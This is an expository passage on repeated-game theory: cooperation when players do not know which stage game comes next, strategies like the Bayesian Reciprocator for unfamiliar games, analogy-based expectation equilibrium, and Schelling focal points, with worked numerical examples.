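Partners who treat each other fairly after a surprise usually give something up now for the sake of later dealings. How much those dealings are worth depends on what they turn out to be, and possibly nobody knows that yet. The folk theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that the players face the same stage game in every round.

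Carroll (2021), in *Dynamic Incentives in Incompletely Specified Environments*, dropped the assumption that players have probabilities for which game comes next. They know only which stage games are possible, and their actions don't affect which one arrives. In each round, they see the game before they act.

Carroll looks for an ex post perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that remain in equilibrium after every history, whatever sequence of games arrives. Even a player who learned which games were coming would have no reason to deviate, so the players don't have to agree on the odds or guess each other's beliefs. This standard is demanding because keeping a promise has to be worthwhile even in the least favorable future. *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2010) had used a similar idea for players who repeat a single game without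 knowing its payoffs.

### A firm and its buyers

In Carroll's example, a firm sells to a new buyer in each round. The buyer can pay 6 for an expensive product or take a worthless one for free. Buyers can't check the quality before they buy, but they know what the firm did in earlier rounds. A discerning buyer values the expensive product at 8 if its quality is high and 0 if it is low. An undiscerning buyer values it at 8 either way.

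Half of the buyers in game A are undiscerning, and two thirds of those in game B are. High quality costs the firm 2 in game A and 1 in game B, while low quality costs nothing. The firm can also sabotage its products, which makes them worthless to everyone and costs the firm 2 in game A and 3 in game B. The firm's payoff comes first in each cell.

| Game A | Buys expensive | Buys expensive only if undiscerning | Buys cheap |
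|---|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| **Low quality** | 6, −2 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Sabotage** | 4, −6 | 1, −3 | −2, 0 |

| Game B | Buys expensive | Buys expensive only if undiscerning | Buys cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | 5, 2 | 3, 4/3 | −1, 0 |
| **Low quality** | 6, −2/3 | 4, 4/3 | 0, 0 |
| **Sabotage** | 3, −6 | 1, −4 | −3, 0 |

A buyer who will never return makes the best reply to what they expect from the firm. Buyers who expect high quality buy the expensive product, those who expect low quality buy it only if they are undiscerning, and those who expect sabotage buy the cheap one. An equilibrium can therefore use only three outcomes, and in each of them the firm's most tempting alternative is low quality.

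| Outcome | Firm's payoff in A | Gain from cheating in A | Firm's payoff in B | Gain from cheating in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| **Low quality** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| **Sabotage** | −2 | 2 | −3 | 3 |

Sabotage is useful as a penance. A firm that has cheated must take a loss before buyers trust it again.

Suppose first that game A arrives in every round. If buyers respond to cheating by expecting low quality forever, the firm gains 2 now and loses 1 in every later round, which deters it only if δ is at least 2/3. A one-round penance, in which the firm sabotages its products before high quality resumes, deters cheating at lower values of δ. The firm gets −2 in that round instead of 4, so it has no reason to cheat if 6δ is at least 2, or δ is at least 1/3. It is then also willing to do the penance, because skipping it gains 2 now but leads to another penance,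 and so to a loss of 6 in the next round.

No other punishment would work at a lower δ. The firm can always get at least 0 by selling low quality, and it never gets more than 4 in equilibrium. So it can lose at most 4 in each later round, which is worth 4δ/(1 − δ) today. That is less than 2 when δ is below 1/3.

If game B arrives in every round, the penance is harder to enforce than high quality, because the firm gains 3 by skipping it. The firm loses 8 from another round of sabotage, since it gets −3 instead of 5. The penance therefore works if 8δ is at least 3, or δ is at least 3/8. Below that, the firm won't sabotage, because even losing 5 in every later round wouldn't outweigh the gain of 3. The only punishment left is low quality, which lowers the firm's payoff by 1 per round and deters cheating only if δ is at least 1/2.

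### When either game may arrive

A one-round penance now has to work in the worst combination of games. The firm may have to sabotage in game B, where skipping the sabotage gains it 3, and then face game A, where another round of sabotage lowers its payoff by only 6. The penance therefore works only if 6δ is at least 3, so δ must be at least 1/2.

A better punishment lowers the threshold to 3/7, but no further. Suppose game B has arrived and the firm expects game A from then on. It can lose at most 4 in each later round, and 4δ/(1 − δ) is less than 3 when δ is below 3/7, so the firm can't be relied on to sabotage in game B. Buyers then have to worry that the firm expects game B forever and would lose only 1 per round by cheating, which isn't enough to protect high quality in either game.

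If δ is between 3/8 and 3/7, high quality can last when game A always arrives and when game B always arrives, but not when either may arrive. The firm is equally patient in all three cases, so not knowing which game comes next is enough to prevent cooperation.

When δ is between 3/7 and 1/2, cooperation is possible if the length of the penance is random. Suppose δ is 0.45 and game A keeps arriving. A penance of one round, followed by high quality forever, is worth −2 + 0.45 × 4/0.55, or about 1.3, to the firm. That penance is too mild to make the firm sabotage in game B. A penance of two rounds is worth about −1.4, and the firm would refuse it because it can get at least 0 by selling low quality.

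A lottery that everyone can see solves this problem by determining, after each round of sabotage, whether high quality resumes. If game A keeps arriving, a 61 percent chance of resuming makes the penance worth exactly 0. The chance has to depend on which games arrive to keep that value at 0 whatever happens. For example, it is 92 percent if the firm has just sabotaged in game B, where the loss is greater, and game A comes next.

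### Why Carroll tracks a gap

Nobody can calculate what each strategy is worth here, as game theorists usually do for repeated games, because the value depends on which games arrive. High quality forever is worth 4 per round if game A always arrives, 5 if game B always arrives, and something in between if both do. Carroll instead looks for the largest gap between reward and punishment that the players can guarantee whatever games arrive. If that gap is at least w per round, it deters any deviation that brings a one-time gain of up to wδ/(1 − δ).

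To find the largest gap, Carroll starts with one that is certainly too large and works out which outcomes it could enforce. The best of these serves as the reward and the worst as the punishment. In each game, the new gap is

(1 − δ) × (firm's payoff from the reward − most it could get by cheating during the punishment) + δ × (old gap).

The smaller result of the two games becomes the next gap to try. With δ = 0.4, the calculation goes as follows.

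| Gap tried | Largest gain it deters | Outcomes it can't enforce | Next gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | none | 6 |
| 6 | 4 | none | 4.8 |
| 4.8 | 3.2 | none | 4.32 |
| 4.32 | 2.88 | sabotage in B | 2.33 |
| 2.33 | 1.55 | also high quality and sabotage in A | 0.93 |
| 0.93 | 0.62 | also high quality in B | 0.37 |

The gap keeps shrinking toward 0, leaving only low quality. It would have settled at 4 with game A alone and at 5 with game B alone.

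### What the firm is owed

The largest gap also determines which longer plans can work. Carroll describes a debt owed to the firm for the gains it has given up. Interest multiplies the debt by 1/δ each round. The debt also falls when the firm earns more than it could get by cheating during the worst punishment, and rises when it earns less. It is never smaller than the gain the firm is giving up in the current round. Carroll proves that a plan without randomness can be part of an ex post perfect equilibrium exactly when buyers always make a best reply and the debt never exceeds wδ/(1 − δ), where w is the largest gap.

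With δ = 1/2, the debt doubles every round and its limit is 4, the largest loss that the firm's future payoffs are sure to make up for. If the firm sells high quality in game A, it gives up 2, so the debt is 2. In the next round the debt doubles to 4, and the firm's payoff of 4 cancels it, but the firm gives up another 2. The debt therefore stays at 2, and the plan can go on forever. A plan that begins with two rounds of sabotage in game A fails because the debt would be 2 after the first round and 2 × 2 + 2 = 6 after the second, which is above the limit.

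Carroll also shows that a single worst punishment can enforce every plan that passes this test. The theorem needs a public lottery and only one player who cares about the future because, without these conditions, the worst punishment may depend on a game that hasn't arrived yet.

Suppose Row and Column both care about the future, and Row has to be punished over the next two rounds. In the first round, Column can give both players 1 or both 0. If Column chooses 0, Row is hurt but Column also loses 1, which it has to get back in the second round. That round could be either of two games. In one, the only way to give Column 1 also gives Row 3, while in the other, Column can get 1 and Row gets nothing. Choosing 0 therefore leaves Row with a total of 3 or 0, depending on the game, while choosing 1 can hold Row to a total of 1 in either. Column has to choose before knowing which game comes next,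 so it can't tell which choice will punish Row more.

*Dynamic Incentives in Incompletely Specified Environments* (2026), the version published in *Econometrica*, reports that the method fails if either condition is missing. This seriously restricts a theory of cooperation, since most partnerships have at least two members who care about the future.

### Two patient partners

In *Uncertain repeated games*, Krasikov and Lamba (2023) made progress on this case by studying very patient players. In one of their examples, two games are equally likely in every round. In the first, Row can do Column a favor, in which case Row loses 1 and Column gains 3.5. In the second, Column can do the same for Row. In either game, they can also choose a compromise that gives each player 0.5, or do nothing and get 0.

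If they always do the favors, each gets 1.25 per round on average. When both know that the odds are even, they can sustain this by threatening to stop after any refusal, provided δ is at least 4/9. But this isn't an ex post perfect equilibrium for any δ below 1, because it could be Row's turn to do the favor in every round from now on, which would give Row −1 each time.

Krasikov and Lamba solve this by limiting how many more favors one player can do than the other. If Row has already done k more favors than Column when it is Row's turn again, the players choose the compromise instead, and the same rule protects Column. In Row's worst case, Row starts out having done k fewer favors than Column, and every later turn is Row's. Row then does 2k favors in a row and gets 0.5 in every round after that. If Row is patient enough, this is better than refusing and getting 0.

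A higher limit brings the average closer to 1.25 but requires more patience. With a limit of 10, each player averages 1.21 and δ has to be about 0.98. With a limit of 100, the average is almost 1.25 and δ has to be about 0.998. Two firms that trade once a year and discount the future at 5 percent have a δ of about 0.95. They could sustain a limit of only 2, which gives an average of 1.1.

Krasikov and Lamba extend this to a folk theorem for any finite set of games. As δ approaches 1, ex post perfect equilibria can come as close as we like to any feasible average payoffs that give each player at least their minmax, the lowest payoff the others can hold them to. Players don't need to know the odds of each game, although the theorist uses them to calculate the averages. The theorem requires each possible game to leave some room to reward and punish every player while keeping them all above their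 minmax.

Cooperation can fail without the last condition. Suppose one game is a Prisoner's Dilemma and the other gives both players 0 whatever they do. If every later game might be the empty one, nobody can punish a defection, so both players always defect, however patient they are. A discount factor can account for a known chance that this happens, but if the players can't put any limit on that chance, they can't cooperate in an ex post perfect equilibrium.

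A second folk theorem uses no probabilities. It covers plans that always keep each player's future payoffs slightly above their minmax, by enough to outweigh any gain from deviating now. Patient players can sustain all such plans if, in every game, the others can hold any player close to their minmax without pushing anyone else below theirs. This condition holds in all symmetric games and in games where players can destroy enough of their own money.

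The proof requires a punishment that is nearly the worst possible whatever games arrive. Krasikov and Lamba illustrate it with two games in which each player loses 1 or 2/3 per round during punishment and gains 0.5 per round from cooperation. If δ is 0.9, the players end the punishment with a probability of 22 percent after a round of the game with the larger loss and 15 percent after a round of the other. The punishment is then worth exactly 0, each player's minmax in both games. For very patient players, ending the punishment by a suitable lottery can therefore avoid the problem that Carroll found with two partners.

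These theorems show that very patient players lose almost nothing under the stricter standard. They don't establish how patient players must be for this to hold in a particular case.

### Games missing from the list

These players all know which games are possible, so their world is large only in that they don't know the odds of each. The model doesn't cover a partner who discovers a move nobody had thought of.

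The players may not need a detailed list, however. In Carroll's model, a gap survives if every possible game, taken separately, can maintain it. At δ = 0.45, the largest gap in the firm's case is 4, which deters gains of up to 3.27. A new game would preserve this gap if it had an enforceable reward worth at least 4 more to the firm than the firm could get by cheating during an enforceable punishment. Buyers could be confident that the game met this condition without being able to describe it. When the game arrived, though, everyone would have to agree on what counted as high quality and what counted as a penance.

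The same test shows that cooperation can be fragile. Suppose buyers can't rule out a recession in which reward and punishment differ by only 2. If the recession might last forever, the gap can't be more than 2, which is only enough to deter gains of up to 1.64. High quality in game A requires the firm to give up a gain of 2, so it is no longer enforceable. Game A then can't maintain any gap at all, and high quality disappears from both games, even if the recession never comes.

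The players also have to know which game they are in. Krasikov and Lamba consider a version of the favors example in which only Row knows. The best equal average falls from 1.25 to 0.75 because Column can no longer match its choice to the game. A budget still lets patient players get close to 0.75. *We Can Cooperate Even When the Monitoring Structure Will Never Be Known* (Yamamoto, 2017) proves a folk theorem for players who see only noisy public signals about a changing situation and can't see each other's actions.

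The assumption that actions don't affect which game comes next is harder to relax. Two fishing boats that take too much this year will face a worse game next year. Krasikov and Lamba give an example in which patient players can always cooperate even though their choices affect the next game, but they expect such cooperation to be possible only when the effect is limited.

Buyers must also know how patient the firm is, since every threshold above depends on δ. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied strategies that remain in equilibrium for every sufficiently high δ. When players can see each other's actions, a version of the folk theorem still holds. But the players in this model repeat a single game, so the result doesn't cover uncertainty about both patience and the next game.

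### Settling for less certainty

Ex post perfect equilibrium may be a stricter condition than real partners need. If the firm and its buyers agreed that games A and B were equally likely in every round, the firm could expect to lose up to 4.5 per later round by cheating. High quality could then last if δ were at least 0.4, whereas without agreed odds δ must be at least 3/7 (about 0.43).

An outsider doesn't always need to know those odds to tell that a plan can work. Carroll gives an example of a plan that fails the ex post test but can work whatever probabilities the players share, as long as they think every game possible. No single punishment works for all of those probabilities, however. Carroll also proves that if players may also dislike unknown odds (ambiguity aversion), any plan that fails the ex post test fails for some attitude the long-run player might have toward the future.

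In *Worst-case Regret in Ambiguous Dynamic Games*, Kostadinov (2023) proposed a weaker standard for players who have no probabilities for which games come next. They choose the strategy that minimizes their regret relative to any alternative under the worst sequence of future games.

In a simplified calculation for Carroll's firm, suppose δ is 0.41 and the firm has to decide whether to do its penance in game B. Refusing gains 3 now but earns 0 per round afterwards, while doing the penance restores high quality. If game A then arrives forever, high quality is worth 2.78 today, so the firm would regret the penance by 0.22. If game B arrives forever, high quality is worth 3.47, so the firm would regret refusing by 0.47. A firm that minimizes its largest regret does the penance, but ex post perfect equilibrium rules this out because it allows no regret.

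Kostadinov describes which outcomes are possible for a given δ, proves a folk theorem, and applies the method to partnerships and to people who share risks. Krasikov and Lamba call the results much more permissive than their own or Carroll's. But buyers can rely on the firm only if they know it thinks about regret. A firm that looked only at its worst possible payoff would refuse the penance, since refusing guarantees it 0 while the penance could give it −0.22.

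## What kind of strategy can cooperate in a game it has never met?

In every possible game, the players in the previous section knew which moves kept a promise and which broke it. In a new game, a player first has to work out what cooperating would mean. Tit for Tat can't do this, because it only copies the partner's last move. Suppose Column has just paid 1 so that Row would get 3. Row can now pay 2 so that Column gets 7, pay 1 so that a third player gets 3, or do nothing. None of these is the move Column made, so Tit for Tat has nothing to copy. Even if every game offers two moves named A and B, copying may fail, because A may help the partner in one game and hurt them in the next.

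Qi and Vul (2020), in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, ran a computer tournament in which the payoffs changed every round. Seven types of player met one another for 100 rounds each. Tit for Tat chose the option with the same letter as its partner's last choice. The other six types maximized their own payoff plus λ times their partner's, where λ was 0 for selfish players, 1 for generous ones and −1 for spiteful ones. Three of these six assumed that the partner chose at random. The other three had a simple theory of mind, inferring the partner's λ from past choices to predict its next one.

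When every game was a Prisoner's Dilemma and option A always meant cooperating, Tit for Tat took over the population. Qi and Vul then allowed any symmetric game in which both players did better if both chose A than if both chose B, and Tit for Tat died out. When they also allowed asymmetric games, Tit for Tat earned no more than a player choosing at random, and selfish players with a theory of mind took over. So a player in changing games has to look at the payoffs. But the selfish players that won defect in every Prisoner's Dilemma, so being able to handle a new game doesn't make a player cooperative.

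### Caring about one's own kind

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed a player that is both adaptable and cooperative, which they call the Bayesian Reciprocator. In each game it chooses the action with the highest value of

own payoff + (each other player's payoff × belief that this player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator).

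The Bayesian Reciprocator gives its partner's payoff as much weight as its own if it is certain that the partner is of its own type, and no weight if it is certain that the partner is not. It resembles Gauthier's conditional cooperator, except that it has to infer what its partner is like. It doesn't need moves to be labelled, because its formula uses only payoffs.

Suppose Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator and can give up 1 so that Alice gains 3. If he assigns probability b to Alice being one too, giving is worth 3b − 1, so he gives when b is above 1/3. The same calculation works in games Bob has never seen. He will give up 2 for Alice to gain 7 if b is above 2/7, and give up 2 for her to gain 3 if b is above 2/3. As his trust in Alice grows, Bob will therefore make larger sacrifices to give her the same benefit.

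Bob starts by thinking that Alice has a 50 percent chance of being a reciprocator, a 25 percent chance of being selfish and caring only about her own payoff, and a 25 percent chance of being an altruist who always values everyone's payoff equally. Suppose Alice moves first and can pay 1 to give Bob 3, and players accidentally do the opposite of what they intend 5 percent of the time. A reciprocator or an altruist would intend to give, and a selfish player would intend to keep the money. The chance of a gift is therefore 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.725. If Alice gives, Bob's belief that she is a reciprocator rises to 0.5 × 0.95/0.725, or about 66 percent.

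| Bob's belief about Alice | Reciprocator | Altruist | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| **Alice gives** | 65.5% | 32.8% | 1.7% |
| **Alice keeps** | 9.1% | 4.5% | 86.4% |
| **Alice keeps after Bob has kept** | 65.5% | 1.7% | 32.8% |

In the last row, Bob moved first and kept the money by accident. Alice now thinks there is only a 9.1 percent chance that Bob is a reciprocator, so if she is one herself, she will keep hers too. Bob understands this, and her refusal makes it more likely that she is a reciprocator, because an altruist would have given anyway. So Bob gives on the next turn, which brings Alice's belief about Bob back to exactly 50 percent, and they start cooperating again. Two Tit for Tat players taking turns would have kept refusing each other until the next accident.

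To reason this way, Bob needs to know what Alice thinks of him, which depends on what she thinks he thinks of her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this regress by assuming that players know which events they have both seen. Bob then assumes that Alice's opinion of him is what an outsider would conclude from those events.

### The Game Generator

To test the Bayesian Reciprocator, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wrote a program called the Game Generator, which produces a new game for every interaction. One player chooses between doing nothing and several ways of helping one of the other players. The program randomly draws the number of options and the cost and benefit of each. The cost to the helper averages 1, and the recipient gains an amount equal to that cost plus a benefit that averages 5. The options come in random order and without labels.

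The simulated populations had 10 players, each a Bayesian Reciprocator, a selfish player or an altruist. Occasionally, one player switched to the type of another, usually one with a high payoff. Players took a random action instead of the one they intended 2.5 percent of the time. When each pair interacted only once or twice, selfish players did best. With three or more interactions per pair, Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type, and the population as a whole earned more. With nine interactions, they stayed ahead as long as the rate of random actions was below 30 percent.

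Bayesian Reciprocators can also cooperate with players they will never meet again, provided enough others are watching. In these simulations each pair met only once, but sometimes the whole population saw what happened. The Bayesian Reciprocators learned from what they saw happen to others as well as from their own experience. This helped them recognize altruists, who kept helping players that everyone knew to be selfish. When everyone saw every interaction, cooperation survived action error rates above 20 percent, but selfish players won once players misperceived 7.5 percent or more of actions. After a misperception, two players hold different beliefs, and each still assumes that the other saw the same thing.

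Tit for Tat couldn't be included in the Game Generator simulations, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also simulated the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with populations of 100. Without the Bayesian Reciprocator, the best cooperative strategy depended on whether the players moved at the same time or took turns, and no strategy kept cooperation going once errors exceeded about 10 percent. The Bayesian Reciprocator did best in both versions for nearly all the settings tested, and kept cooperation going at error rates two to three times as high.

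Other strategies that learn about their partners have had less general success. *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studies a player who estimates how likely the partner is to cooperate after each kind of move and then copies those probabilities. The players moved between a richer and a poorer Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on their moves. The strategy resisted many simpler ones, but its success depended on which rivals were present and on the rule for moving between the two games. It also works only if the moves are already labelled as cooperation or defection.

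### What the Bayesian Reciprocator has to know

In the Game Generator, everyone can see how much each option would require someone to give up and who would benefit, but partners in a large world often can't. If Bob thinks Alice would give up 1 unit of payoff by doing a favor when she would really give up 10, he will mistake a reasonable refusal for selfishness. The doctors and the health authority on Vancouver Island disagreed about how much help was fair even though they knew each other well.

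The simulated players also know which types might exist, so their beliefs contain a grain of truth from the start. The selfish types consider only their payoff in the current game. A selfish player who planned ahead could help others until just before the end, like the imitators in the reputation argument of Kreps and his coauthors. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can imitate a Bayesian Reciprocator without adopting its way of valuing others. That is true of players who never plan ahead, but a patient selfish player could behave like one, without valuing others, for as long as doing so served its own interests.

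The Bayesian Reciprocator also aims to help only other reciprocators. If Bob becomes 90 percent sure that Alice is an altruist, he can be at most 10 percent sure that she is a reciprocator, so he stops giving up 1 for her to gain 3, even though she keeps helping him. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the strategy "parochial" for this reason. All the reciprocators in the simulations were identical, so the strategy may do worse where several groups have each developed their own form of conditional cooperation.

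The games are also easier than many real ones. One player decides at a time, and every form of help gives the recipient more than the helper loses. In an average favor, the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 6, so a belief above 1/6 is enough to justify helping. The players never have to agree on how to divide a gain, which the buyers and sellers in Gibbons and colleagues' experiment found hardest.

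### Treating similar games alike

People can also handle a new game with less effort by treating it like one they already know. Suppose Row uses a single rule for all encounters, without checking whether the partner will be back. Cooperating gains Row 3 in a repeated encounter, because the partner returns the favor later, and loses Row 1 in a one-time encounter. If a share p of encounters are repeated, cooperating gains Row an average of 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1. Row should therefore cooperate with everyone if more than a quarter of encounters are repeated.

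If Row could tell the two kinds of encounter apart, it would cooperate only in repeated ones and average 3p. Cooperating with everyone lowers that average by 1 − p. If 90 percent of encounters are repeated, checking is worthwhile only if it reduces Row's payoff by less than 0.1 per encounter, so it may well be sensible for Row to cooperate even with strangers it will never see again. But cooperating with everyone has the same weakness as cooperation in Carroll's model, where one bad game could ruin the others. If strangers hear that Row is generous and come in large numbers, p may fall below a quarter. Row would then do better to cooperate with no one, including partners who would have cooperated in return.

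Partners may also group games in this way when they predict each other. *Analogy-based Expectation Equilibrium* (Jehiel, 2005) introduced an equilibrium concept in which each player sorts situations into classes and knows only how people behave on average in each class. Players choose a best reply as if others behaved that way in every situation in the class. The averages must be correct, and situations that arise more often count for more in them.

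Players who know only how often the other gives on average can cooperate even in a game with a known end. Suppose Row and Column take turns for ten turns, starting with Row. On each turn, the player can pay 1 to give the other 3, or can stop the game. Column has no reason to give on the tenth turn, so by backward induction Row should stop on the first. But suppose the players know only the averages, and both give until Column stops on the tenth turn. Column has then given on four of its five turns, or 80 percent of the time. On the ninth turn, Row expects to get back 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 for a cost of 1, and so gives. Row is wrong about that turn, but the average is correct and the pattern can continue. Row ends up with 7 and Column with 11, whereas both would get nothing if Row stopped on the first turn.

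In *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, Jehiel (2026) explains why players in such games stop either very early or very late. If Column always stopped on the sixth turn, Row would have given on every turn it had, so Column would expect another gift on the seventh turn and would not want to stop.

Pooling data from games with different labels can also help players cooperate. Suppose that A means giving way and B means pushing ahead in half of their encounters, and the reverse in the other half. Each player gets 3 if both give way and 0 if both push. If only one pushes, that player gets 4 and the other gets 2. The players know which game they are in, but they only have records of how often people chose A and B overall. If everyone always gives way, both letters appear equally often, so each player thinks the partner is as likely to push as not. Giving way then seems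 worth 2.5 and pushing only 2, so everyone keeps giving way, although a player with separate records for each game would know that pushing gets 4 rather than 3.

Pooling of this kind cannot produce cooperation in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is better whatever the partner does, but it can produce fair offers. Jehiel considers people who sometimes bargain back and forth and sometimes make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If bargaining is much more common and people pool the two, they expect others to reject greedy offers in both, so they make balanced offers even when the other side would have accepted less.

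People who rely on coarse averages are also easy to deceive. In another of Jehiel's examples, an employer decides after a probation period whether to supervise an employee. The employer knows only how hard patient and impatient employees work on average over their whole time in the job. Impatient employees slack during probation, so the employer supervises them and they work hard afterwards, which raises their average. A patient employee can copy that average by working hard for about half of a long probation. The employer then leaves this employee unsupervised, and the employee stops working.

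### Which games do people merge?

Jehiel mostly takes the classes as given. In *Learning Across Games*, Mengel (2008) lets players simultaneously learn which games to distinguish and how to play them, with a cost for each extra class. Players repeat whatever has worked well. If the cost is small, they learn to keep all the games separate exactly when no two games share an equilibrium action.

Even a tiny cost can stop players from coordinating. In one of Mengel's examples, two players face three games at random. In the first, both get 2 if they choose the same action and 1 if they don't. In the second, both get 2 if they choose different actions and 1 if they don't. In the third, one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random.

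If neither of the first two games makes up half of all encounters, the only stable outcome is that players treat all three games alike and always choose at random. Once a partner does this, a player gains nothing by telling the games apart. Players then average 1.5 in the first two games, where they could have had 2. This happens even if the third game makes up only 2 percent of encounters and the others 49 percent each.

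The choice of classes may itself be a coordination problem. Jehiel and Weber (2025) studied players who sort games to predict their opponents as accurately as possible. In some environments, several ways of sorting can each last once players use them, so players can end up with different beliefs about the same games. In others, no single way lasts, and players have to mix between several.

### How behavior spreads from game to game

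Players can carry behavior from one game to another without sorting games into fixed classes. In *Contagion through learning*, Steiner and Stewart (2008) studied players who never meet the same game twice and judge each new one by their results in the games closest to it. Each player chooses whether to invest in a joint project. Investing yields θ if the partner also invests and θ − 1 if not, while not investing yields 0. When θ is above 1, investing is best whatever the partner does, and when θ is below 0, it never is. In between, the game is a kind of Stag Hunt, where investing corresponds to hunting stag.

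The players soon learn to invest whenever θ is above 1. Suppose they then meet a game with θ = 0.95 and give equal weight to all past games within 0.1 of it. In a quarter of those games θ was above 1 and the partner invested. Even if the partner never invested in the rest, investing would have earned about 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.2 on average. So they invest at 0.95 too, which makes investing look good in games slightly below that, and the process repeats at lower values of θ.

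Not investing spreads upward from games with θ below 0 in the same way. The two processes meet at θ = 1/2, where the partner invested in half of the similar games, so investing earns θ − 1/2 = 0 on average. This result doesn't depend on the players' initial beliefs or how narrowly they define similarity, as long as they give equal weight to games on either side of the current one.

This helps cooperation when θ is above 1/2 and hurts it when θ is below 1/2. Subtracting 3 from every payoff in the first section's Stag Hunt and dividing by 4 gives an equivalent game with θ = 1/4. Two optimistic hunters who played only that game, over and over, could keep hunting stag, but if they learned from a range of easier and harder hunts, they would end up hunting hare. The argument requires that games with θ above 1 and games with θ below 0 both sometimes occur, and that players find out what they would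 have earned from the action they didn't take.

### Evidence from experiments

Steffen Huck, Jehiel and colleagues tested analogy classes in the laboratory in 2011. Participants played two different games equally often. Some saw separate records of how people in the other role had played each game, while others saw only combined records. Jehiel reports that participants' choices were quite close to what the theory predicts. In further versions, participants saw the raw data. When the data were hard to process, some focused on simplified totals like those produced by pooling different games.

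This is good evidence that people rely on averages when they have nothing better, but weaker evidence about which games they would group together on their own, since there were only two to choose from. Jehiel thinks experimental testing of the theory is still at an early stage.

Mengel used the theory to explain an experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, published in 2001. Two travelers who have lost identical antiques each claim between 180 and 300. Both receive the lower of the two claims, and if the claims differ, the higher claimant also pays R to the lower one. With any R above 1, a traveler earns more by claiming slightly less than the other, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180. Each participant played once, and different people played with different values of R. About 80 percent claimed 180 when R was 180, but about 80 percent claimed 300 when R was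 5.

Mengel suggests that people usually meet situations in which R is 0 and a high claim does no harm, and that they treat a small R the same way. If the other traveler claims 300, claiming 299 earns 304, a gain of only 4, so learning to notice such games isn't worthwhile unless they are common. A penalty of 180 is too large to ignore, so people treat that game separately. The theory could have failed here, because it couldn't explain the opposite pattern under any assumption about past experience or the effort of telling games apart.

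But nobody measured what these participants had experienced outside the laboratory, and the result has a simpler explanation. When R is 5, someone who expects most people to claim 300 loses at most 4 by doing the same, and may not bother to look for anything better. This doesn't explain why people expect strangers to claim 300 in a game none of them has played before.

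## How do agents settle on the same option without an agreed plan?

People can often make the same choice as a stranger in a game neither has played before. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people to imagine meeting someone in New York on a set date, with no agreed time or place and no way to communicate. According to the American Economic Association, the most popular answer was to wait under the clock in Grand Central Station at noon. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling introduced the term "focal point" for prominent answers like this one.

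Two people who each choose at random among ten indistinguishable meeting places will meet one time in ten. Now suppose one place is prominent, and each person goes there with probability 0.6 and spreads the other 0.4 evenly over the remaining nine. They meet at the prominent place with probability 0.36 and somewhere else with probability 9 × (0.4/9)², or about 0.02, so they meet about 38 percent of the time. Each could do better by always going to the prominent place, because the other person will be there 60 percent of the time. If both work this out, they always meet. Even a slightly prominent place is enough if each knows that the other also sees it as prominent.

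### What the payoff table leaves out

A payoff table for this game has ten rows and ten columns, with a 1 where the two choices match and a 0 everywhere else. The game has ten equally good Nash equilibria in which both players are sure to go to the same place. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, prove that the only way to play without using the names of the options is to choose each with equal probability, which again gives a one in ten chance of meeting. People do better because they use information that isn't in the table: the names and what they know about the places.

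Payoffs don't fully settle which option to choose, even when one equilibrium is clearly better. In a game called Hi-Lo, two players, Row and Column, get 10 each if both choose Hi, 1 each if both choose Lo, and nothing if they differ. Row should choose Hi if the chance of Column doing so is above 1 in 11, but Column's choice depends in the same way on what Column expects from Row. Misyak, Melkonyan and colleagues (2014), in *Unwritten rules*, point out that Row can't resolve this circularity by simulating Column. People nevertheless choose Hi without difficulty.

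### What each player notices

Michael Bacharach's variable frame theory includes what players notice in the description of the game. Bacharach and Bernasconi (1997) explain in *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points* that players choose rationally, but their perceptions determine which game they play. A player's "frame" is the set of attributes they think about.

Suppose two people must choose the same block out of ten, one red and nine blue. Someone who notices color can choose the red block, a random blue block, or a random block from all ten. The two are certain to match if both choose red, but have a 1 in 9 chance if both choose a random blue block and a 1 in 10 chance if both choose from all ten. Noticing color therefore turns the problem into a version of Hi-Lo, with red as Hi. Bacharach and Stahl (1997) make clear that the theory also needs a principle of payoff dominance, by which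 players choose the equilibrium that is best for both. The theory explains how a matching problem becomes a Hi-Lo game, but it must assume that people can solve Hi-Lo.

The theory also distinguishes what one player notices from what that player expects the other to notice. Suppose three blocks are red and seven are blue, and one of the blue blocks has a faint scratch. People who miss the scratch choose a red block at random. If Row sees the scratch and chooses that block, Row will match only a partner who has seen it too. If everyone ignored the scratch and chose a random red block, two players would match one time in three. Choosing the scratched block is therefore better only if more than a third of people notice the scratch, however obvious it looks to Row.

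In *The Nature of Salience* (1994), Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden asked one group to give any answer to open questions and another to try to give the same answer as an unknown partner. When asked for a day of the year, about 6 percent of the first group and 44 percent of the second wrote 25 December. When asked for a positive number, the first group most often chose 7 (11 percent), while 40 percent of the second group chose 1.

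The people who chose 1 were not just writing down the first number that came to mind, which Mehta and colleagues call primary salience. They may have been guessing what came to their partner's mind (secondary salience), or looking for a rule that would pick out a single answer if both followed it, such as "take the first number" (Schelling salience). To separate these two explanations, Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues later added a group who had to guess what others had picked. Their Amsterdam experiment suggested that people look for a shared rule, but their Nottingham experiment suggested that people guess at each other's favorites.

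### Reducing Paris to three places

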